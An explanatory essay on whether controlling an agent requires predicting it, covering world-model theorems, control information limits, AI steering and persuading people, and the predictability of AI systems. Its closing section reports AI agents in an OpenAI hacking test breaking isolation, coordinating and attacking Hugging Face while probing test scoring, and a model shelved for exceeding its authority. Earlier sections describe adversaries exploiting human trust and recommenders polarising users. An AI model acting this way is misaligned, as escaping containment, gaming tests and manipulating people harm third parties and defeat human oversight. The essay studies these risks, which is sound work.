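Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the list could give the same response to every state. For example, a captain who wants a dry cabin might keep the porthole shut in all weathers. His rule is definite and works perfectly, but it contains no information about the weather. The criticism seems fair, and it means the 1970 theorem gives little support to the idea that controllers must predict.

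Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. Their agent is in an environment with a finite number of states, and it can reach each state from any other. It can see which state it is in and receives goals of up to n steps in sequence, including choices between two such sequences. If it does nearly as well as possible on these goals, anyone who watches its choices can work out the probability that each action leads to each outcome.

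For example, someone could tell a robot to pull a lever 100 times and let it choose in advance whether its goal is for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If it switches goals when k reaches about 30, its choices reveal that the lever opens the door about 30% of the time, without anyone asking it for a probability.

The theorem also says how accurate the agent's implicit model must be. If an action really leads to some result with probability P, and the agent always achieves at least 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, the error in the recovered probability is at most

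√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 50% and δ = 10%, the error could be as large as 24 percentage points for goals of 11 steps, but only 7 points for 101 steps and 2 points for 1,001. Long plans need an accurate model because they can go wrong in so many places.

The researchers also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error.

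Richens and colleagues also prove, however, that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the size of these probabilities. That helps explain why a thermostat can work with such a crude model. Their main theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can't.

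This does not prove the converse, that a predictor can control what it predicts. The model in the theorem is more than a forecast, because it covers what would follow from each action the agent could take. An agent that plans well can use such a model to pursue any clearly defined goal. But the theorem assumes that the agent's actions can bring about every state, which is not true of an astronomer watching an eclipse.

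### How much control information can buy

A result from 2000 puts a number on what a controller gains by observing. It measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_open is the most entropy a controller can remove from a system without observing it, and ΔH_closed is what it can remove if it observes the system first. I(X; C) is the number of bits the observation provides about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

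Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make the switch's position any less uncertain. If it looks first, it can make sure the switch always ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If its observation is right 90% of the time, it gets 0.53 bits of information. The switch then ends up off 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the minimum possible under the formula.

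If a reset button turns the switch off whatever its position, the controller no longer needs any information. Similarly, a jailer who locks a cell decides where the prisoner spends the night without having to predict where he would have gone. The two terms on the right of the formula can substitute for each other, so a rival with enough force may need to predict very little.

The formula also gives the minimum information needed to steer a chaotic system by repeated correction. If errors double every day whichever available push the controller uses, the controller needs at least one new bit of information a day just to hold the system in place. That isn't much, which supports the readers of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* who thought chaotic systems might be easy to steer.

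But the formula gives only an upper limit. Touchette and Lloyd call removing uncertainty a prerequisite for control, and it doesn't guarantee the intended result. A controller that always left the switch on by mistake would remove as much entropy as one that always set it correctly.

We should also be careful about applying the formula to people, who remember what a controller did to them and adapt. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves to future work the study of controllers that use memory, learning and adaptation.

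### Steering people through three games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a model that predicts people's choices can be used to steer them. For each of three simple games, they trained a small neural network on records of people's choices until it could predict the next one. They then trained a second system, the adversary, to influence the first network's choices by controlling what it was shown or how it was rewarded. They used the network for this because the training required far more games than people could have played. Finally, they tested the adversary on people it had not encountered before.

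In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes earned a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people favour one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just give the target more. People still chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

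The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It put rewards on the target square when it expected the person to choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards when it expected the person not to choose the other square. With people who tended to alternate, it placed a reward on the other square just after they had tried it, when they were about to switch back.

These tactics worked well only against the kind of player the adversary had trained on, even in a game with two options. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but one trained on human data managed only 55% against the same algorithm. The adversary trained on the algorithm did little better against simulated humans, at 58%.

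The second game required people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how the person was doing. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This increase of about a quarter is modest, but it shows that a predictor can cause people to make more errors just by using knowledge of how people in general behave.

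The third game gave people a reason to trust the adversary. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which chose how much to return. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot in the early rounds to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that chose its repayments at random.

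Another version tried to equalize the two sides' total earnings, and it produced a smaller gap between them than either the greedy adversary or the random partner did. The same ability to predict people could therefore serve either a selfish goal or a fair one, as one would expect if an agent's predictive ability is separate from its goals.

These experiments are good evidence that a predictive model of people can be used to steer them. But the adversary decided every reward or symbol that people saw, which few manipulators outside a laboratory can do. Its influence was also far from complete. If every choice in the first game had been a 70–30 gamble, the adversary would have removed only 0.12 bits of the one bit of uncertainty in each choice.

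Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that a manipulator puts people in unusual situations, where a model that learned from ordinary behaviour may predict badly. That could be one reason the adversary did better against its practice network (76%) than against people (70%). Unlike this adversary, though, a real manipulator could keep learning from the people it manipulated.

### Predictions that change what they predict

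Sometimes a prediction itself influences the outcome. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 30% plus half the chance a famous forecaster gives her, because donors like to back winners. If he says 30%, she has a 45% chance. If he then says 45% for the next candidate like her, that candidate has a 52.5% chance. If he keeps adjusting this way, his forecasts settle at 60%, where candidates win as often as he predicts.

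In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a forecast like this performatively stable. They prove that repeatedly refitting a model to the latest data leads to a stable forecast if the scoring rule is well behaved and people don't react too strongly. In the election example, the second condition means that raising the forecast by one point must raise the candidate's chance by less than one point.

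A stable forecast doesn't always score best. At 60%, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24. If he says 100%, candidates win 80% of the time and his score improves to 0.20. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but here he gains by exaggerating because that makes the election more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. A system trained only for accuracy could learn to do the same if its training took account of its influence.

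How much anyone can gain this way depends on how many people they can affect. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this for firms as the largest average change in users' behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. For instance, if a shopping site could change what 40% of its customers buy by reordering its search results, and each changed purchase counts as 1, its performative power is at least 0.4.

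A firm with little performative power can do no better than fit its model to people as they are, while a firm with a lot can profit by changing them. Hardt and colleagues show in a simple model that this power is greatest for monopolies, falls with competition and outside options, and rises with personalisation. So two firms with equally accurate models could differ greatly in how far they can steer their customers, which is a strong reason to doubt that better prediction is enough for control.

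The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that this kind of steering is already widespread. He claims that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks get more of them by changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the algorithms may push people towards extremes.

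The claim needs a small correction, because a platform gains from making a user more predictable only if the change makes her reliably want something it can supply. Suppose a reader clicks on half of the political articles she sees, whichever side they favour. If the platform turns her into a partisan who clicks on 80% of articles from one side and 5% from the other, it can show her only articles from the side she prefers and get 80 clicks per hundred instead of 50. If she instead lost interest in politics and clicked on 5% of everything, she would be even easier to predict, but the platform would get only 5 clicks per hundred.

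Simulations show that Russell's mechanism can work. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender on simulated users whose views shifted with what they read. It learned to polarise them early so that they would click more consistently later. But the researchers had built users who could be polarised, so the result doesn't show whether real people respond that way.

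Whether a recommender has the incentive that Russell describes also depends on how engineers train it. One that picks each article by its chance of an immediate click is not rewarded for changing what the reader will want next month. It could still change her preferences as a side effect, and regular retraining could reinforce the change. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over months would have the incentive.

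In the best-known field experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking algorithms of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation didn't change detectably. This counts against large, quick effects but doesn't rule out slow ones, since many participants had already used algorithmic feeds for years. The experiment also didn't measure whether users had become easier to predict, which is what Russell's claim is about.

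### Whether knowing the individual helps a persuader

Persuasion is a more direct test of whether predicting a particular person makes her easier to steer. If it does, a persuader who knows something about her should do better than an equally skilled one who doesn't. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, an early set of seven sub-studies, found that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to traits such as personality or political orientation.

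The most widely cited evidence is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. The researchers then compared how often people moved towards their opponent's view.

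When GPT-4 had the six personal facts, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than in debates between two people without personal information. The odds were 22% higher when GPT-4 didn't have the facts and 16% lower when a human opponent had them, but both of those differences could easily be due to chance.

The 81% figure combines two possible advantages, being GPT-4 and knowing the person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without facts about the person isolates the second. The facts raised the odds by 49%, but the 95% range ran from −3% to +128%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the p-value to 0.07, and withdrew the claim that personalised GPT-4 had clearly beaten the ordinary version.

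The mistaken reading has spread anyway. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), finds that it matters very little. In the study, 19 language models tried to change the minds of almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. The table shows how much various changes added to the average shift in opinion, which was about 8 points when the researchers simply told a model to be as persuasive as it could.

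| Change | Extra shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Sending the reply that another model predicts will work best, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Sending the reply that another model predicts will work best, open-source models | 2.32 |
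| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |

The researchers tried personalising in three ways. They put the person's views in the model's instructions, trained models on conversations with personal data attached, and used personal data to choose among possible replies. None of these added more than one point in any experiment.

Prediction did help in another form. For the second and fifth rows, the researchers trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would change someone's mind. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Steering requires this kind of prediction because it compares the consequences of different actions. But it seems to have helped mostly by identifying which replies work on people in general.

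Personal information may have added so little because people respond to the same arguments in much the same way. Or perhaps people differ a great deal and the models couldn't work out how, which would fit the studies in which AI simulations missed most of what makes a person's answers unusual. If the second explanation is right, better models could gain much more from personal data. The study used models from May 2025 or earlier, so it can't settle this.

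Other evidence is mixed and fairly thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly tested personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two experiments. Appeals that the researchers had tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, so a persuader who mispredicts someone can do worse than one who uses a generic appeal. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that changes in a chatbot's conversational style affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated.

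### How AI out-persuades experts

AI can persuade better than humans even if it gains little from knowing its audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

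| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead but didn't close it. The AI normally sent about 294 words almost at once, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it and the coached debaters were equally persuasive.

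The volume of information seems to explain most of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changes of mind as accurate ones. But the restriction changed both length and speed, so it can't show which mattered more.

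This suggests that being hard to predict offers little protection from persuasion, because a persuader that works on nearly everyone has little need to know who it is talking to. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined.

But the influence mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations might keep the effect going, but nobody has tested that yet. The participants were also paid to take part, while people outside an experiment can leave the conversation whenever they want.

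In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered people another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A system may be very good at predicting or persuading and still have little power if people limit what it can reach. They think policy should focus on preventing AI from gaining power, since capability will be much harder to restrain.

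Others think capability will turn into power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes two ways this could happen. People may hand most decisions to AI because it decides better, and AI may take control of other decisions by manipulating situations. Only the second requires the AI to foresee how people will react. The main counterargument it lists is that people don't generally lose power by owning software far more capable than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. That is true of a route planner, but it's less reassuring about software that can try to persuade its owner.

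Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only just, since Metaculus's bots had almost drawn level with its professional forecasters by summer 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a ceiling on forecasting accuracy because so much of politics is unpredictable for anyone. We would see a near tie whether AI and people had both reached that ceiling or AI was on its way to overtaking people.

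Their prediction about persuasion is harder to check. AI now clearly beats skilled people at changing opinions in text conversations, so there was more room to improve on human ability than sceptics might have expected. But people lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and they often give to charity without being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to earlier persuasion tests, including one with a £20 bonus, and it applies even more strongly to a £1 bonus.

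The trust game comes closer, because the greedy adversary got people to hand over money they would have done better to keep. The amounts were a few cents, though, and the researchers didn't compare the adversary with a skilled human swindler. A proper test would mean trying to talk people into something that seriously harmed them, which researchers can't ethically do, so better evidence may have to come from real cases of fraud.

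## Whether people must be able to predict an AI system to control it

People might lose control of an AI system because they can't predict what it will do, even if it can't predict them. Engineers who can't foresee a system's behaviour will struggle to decide when to stop it or what it should have access to.

### Why foresight might defeat itself

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend a strong version of this worry in *Pessimism about AI safety*, a paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that the most basic problem in AI safety is predicting what AI systems will do, rather than alignment, which many researchers would name. Alignment means building systems whose goals match people's, and we can't tell whether a system's goals match without some idea of what it will do, so solving alignment requires solving prediction first.

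They suspect that the prediction problem has no solution, because intelligence makes a system harder to predict. They reason that if a much less intelligent observer can easily predict a system, the system probably isn't very intelligent. Developers who rely on predicting a system to keep it safe would therefore lose that ability as the system improved.

Their main argument is about deliberation, the process of weighing reasons before reaching a decision.

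1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out where they lead.
2. If a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent system would do harm, the system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result without deliberating.
3. Therefore no such procedure exists.

The word "simple" matters because Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that someone with a detailed enough picture of a man's brain could predict whether he will choose pasta or ratatouille. But the prediction would take far more computation than the choice itself, so it wouldn't help him skip the deliberation.

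The first premise seems too strong. A prisoner in a locked cell can be certain that she won't sleep at home tonight, however long she deliberates. Similarly, engineers might show, without following a system's reasoning, that it lacks the means to do a particular kind of harm. This works only while the restrictions on the system hold, though, and a more intelligent system is more likely to find a way round them.

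Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that the argument also doesn't rule out predictions that fall short of certainty. For example, a person can be fairly sure, without much thought, that he won't have ice cream for dinner. They reply that when the stakes are this high, a probability is good enough only if somebody can prove how far off it might be, and nobody can do this for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent. It is reasonable to want such a proof, but nobody has one for the human generals in charge of nuclear weapons either, which is also worrying.

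They also discuss a 2021 argument from computer science, by Alfonseca and colleagues, that no single checker can judge whether every possible AI is safe. For example, an AI might run whatever program it is given and start hurting people if the program finishes. To judge this AI, a checker would have to work out whether the program finishes, and no general method can do that for every program. By the same reasoning, no single checker can decide whether every possible program works as a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators because they only need to check the one they have built. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this reply but add that very intelligent systems, unlike calculators, can probably run any program, so developers have to show that a particular system's behaviour won't depend on a program nobody can check.

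### A proof that nobody can foresee everything

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a much shorter proof that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which Yampolskiy defines as a system smarter than any person. Someone who could predict its decisions could make the same ones herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence and contradict the definition. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) repeats the proof as part of a longer argument about control.

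For a single game, the proof is nearly right, but it covers only people who have to work out the moves unaided. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess program Stockfish this way could play those moves and would be just as good. Someone could also predict the moves by running a second copy of Stockfish, but that wouldn't make them any better at chess.

Matching a machine's moves in one game also falls far short of matching its general intelligence. Anyone who agrees with Ned Block that an unintelligent machine could hold a conversation by looking up its replies must altogether reject the inference from matching moves to equal intelligence. Some decisions are also easy to predict however intelligent the system is. For example, a child can predict how a superintelligence trying to answer correctly would respond when asked for 2 + 2.

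The larger problem is that the conclusion rules out very little. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a version of the paper with the subtitle "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Because the subtitle says "all", it would still be true if a system made 1,000 decisions a day and people foresaw 999 of them. Whether they kept control would depend on what the other decision was, which can't be determined from the proof.

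Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says people can still predict better than chance, and can often foresee the overall result without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. He concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility" but that people can still make AI safer. This conclusion is weaker than the word "impossibility" might suggest, because few engineers would claim 100% safety for a bridge.

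He also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This is probably true on average, but a human expert beat the superhuman Go program KataGo by relying on its tendency to misjudge rings of stones. The expert could foresee that mistake even though he could not foresee most of KataGo's play.

### Being sure of the result but not the moves

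We can often predict what an agent will achieve without being able to predict what it will do. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish 17. A person playing against it can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

Yudkowsky's example is a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict her turns, but he can be confident that they will arrive. He only needs to know that she wants to get him there, and that she knows the city and drives well enough to do it. He doesn't even need to know where in the city they started.

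We can predict that a driver will reach the airport without knowing which turns she will take, because she chooses each turn to get there and takes another road if she finds one closed. In pinball, nothing corrects the ball's course in this way, so a little uncertainty about each bounce soon leaves us with no idea where the ball will be. Even a thermostat is predictable in the way the driver is, since its owner can predict that the room will be at 20 degrees tonight without knowing when the heating will come on.

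For the same reason, a beginner can sensibly believe that a world chess champion is better than an ordinary grandmaster. She can't tell their play apart, so she would guess the same moves for both, but she should still bet on the champion to win.

According to the supplement, the individual moves of smarter AI systems will be harder to predict, but it will be easier to predict that the systems will achieve their goals. This is good news only if we know what those goals are and want them achieved. If the visitor's driver were a kidnapper, her knowledge of the city would make her more likely to get him somewhere he didn't want to be.

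People know Stockfish's goal because its programmers built it to win at chess. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we don't know the goals of the systems most likely to become generally intelligent, whichever of three views we take of what a system's goals are.

On the first view, a goal is just a summary of behaviour. Saying that rabbits want carrots means that they tend to eat them, so we would have to predict the behaviour before we could know the goal. On the second, a system learns its goals in training, and they may not be the ones its developers intended. A robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth might instead have learned to like red floors, and might start painting the ground if given red paint. On the third, engineers write the goal directly into the system. That would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard it as a fantasy for systems that developers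 train rather than program.

Their objection to the first view is too hasty. We can learn that rabbits like carrots by watching some rabbits, then use this to predict others, without circularity. The real difficulty is that good behaviour under familiar conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour under new ones. The taxi-route models showed this, and the robot would likewise have looked perfectly well behaved until it got the paint.

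Knowing that a system's goal is acceptable isn't enough if some ways of reaching it are unacceptable. Stockfish can make only legal moves, so nobody has to worry about how it wins, but the driver could get her friend to the airport on time by driving along the pavement. Yampolskiy thinks most ways of reaching any desirable state of the world are unsafe, usually because of their side effects.

It is also hard to forbid a method that nobody has thought of. Yampolskiy quotes researchers who call an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win in ways that people couldn't have recognised in advance as successful. They argue that people in the tenth century couldn't have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. The opposing argument is that people know some subjects well enough to rule things out. Even a very intelligent agent, for instance, shouldn't be able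 to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

### Predicting when a system will work

Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (2026), propose that researchers predict whether a system's results will be valid, meaning correct, safe or whatever else its users need. This is easier than predicting the system's behaviour. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car needs to know before she gets in whether it will take her to her destination safely, but she doesn't need to know when it will brake.

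They imagine six self-driving cars that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One car's failures depend mainly on how winding the road is, another's depend mainly on how foggy it is, and two others show no simple pattern. Suppose the first car failed on every winding road and nowhere else. Its owner could keep to straight roads and always arrive, whereas the owner of a car with no pattern would face a 37.5% chance of failure on every trip.

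Zhou and colleagues measure a system's unpredictability by the best expected score that any predictor with a given budget could get, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The budget matters because a car whose behavior depends on both bends and fog will look erratic to someone who tracks only the bends. A preprint of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (first posted in 2023 and later revised), also defines a system's validity envelope as the largest set of conditions in which the system succeeds at least as often as its users require and the predictor's average error stays below a chosen limit. Users would run the system only inside the envelope.

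A predictable system isn't necessarily a good one. In another example, a language model sends customers' complaints to one of five departments. A model that always picks the right department is perfectly predictable, but so is one that always picks a wrong one. (The paper gives a model that picks at random a predictability of only 20%. This seems to be a mistake, since anyone who always predicted that it would be wrong would be right 80% of the time.)

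The approach has had some practical success. In one experiment, researchers trained a small program to predict when versions of GPT-3 would fail at reformatting data. They rejected any request the program gave less than a 1% chance of success, which avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. If a model would otherwise get 600 of 1,000 requests right, this rule would reject 184 failures and 9 successes, raising accuracy on the requests it answers from 60% to 73%. That improvement is useful for reformatting data, but 73% would be far too low if each remaining failure could do serious harm.

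People seem to be worse than programs at predicting when an AI will succeed. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, who asked ordinary people to make such predictions. Their average Brier score was about 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. They judged the AI as if it were a person, distrusting it after one slip on a question that seemed easy and trusting it too much after one success on a hard question. Putting a person in charge of an AI system may therefore not help much unless that person has a better way to tell when it is about to fail.

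### How well the predictions work on new tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this approach. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

The researchers wrote 18 scales for how much a question demands of a particular ability or area of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, social science or understanding other people's beliefs. A language model then rated 16,108 test questions on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict whether the model would get a question right. The program used these ratings and another for how hard the answer was to guess.

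The researchers measured the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a question that a model got right than to one that the same model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They always tested the program on questions it hadn't seen. In the hardest test, they also held back whole benchmarks, which are collections of related tasks.

| Model | Questions it got right | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
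|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of all 15, weighted towards the better models | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated. They were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

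These results don't fit a simple trade-off between intelligence and predictability. GPT-4o was much more capable than the older Babbage-002, and its successes were easier to predict. But the prediction scores for o1 and the other models that reason at length fell furthest on new benchmarks, where foresight would matter most. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that their collection had too few very hard questions and didn't cover enough combinations of demands. If so, better data would help. All 15 models are now old, so we don't know how well the method works on the strongest systems of late 2026.

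Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the same work, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. The nearest figure in the 2025 version of the study is GPT-4o's score of 0.88, but that is for familiar tasks and isn't a percentage of correct predictions. Someone who predicted that o1 would get every question right would be correct 84% of the time, but would score only 0.5 on the study's measure because she made the same prediction for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong.

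More importantly, the study predicts whether a model can answer a question, but the risk of losing control depends mostly on whether the model will behave well. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the study's co-authors, describes extending the method to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, as future work that could help with alignment and control.

### Unforeseen behaviour in 2026

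Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, as it explained in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). They had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the research organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

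The agents seem to have succeeded because they had enough access to do something their operators hadn't foreseen. They must have predicted a good deal about how computer systems would respond, but that is different from out-predicting a rival, and these findings don't suggest that they succeeded by being better than people at predicting people. Real isolation would have stopped the attack even if OpenAI hadn't foreseen it, though if OpenAI had foreseen it, it could presumably have fixed the isolation first.

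According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. People might have guessed that agents in a test would be interested in how to score well, but they didn't foresee that the agents' route would run through another company's computers. Similarly, the visitor would have been wrong to trust his driver if she had reached the airport by driving along the pavement.

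OpenAI also didn't identify its agents until a week after the attack ended. People need very little foresight if they can see a system's mistakes at once and undo them, but much more otherwise.

A second case shows that people can sometimes keep control of a system because they know they can't rely on it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authority in internal tests. OpenAI could make that decision without predicting which limits the model would break, or when. But a model withheld from the public can still do harm from inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests.
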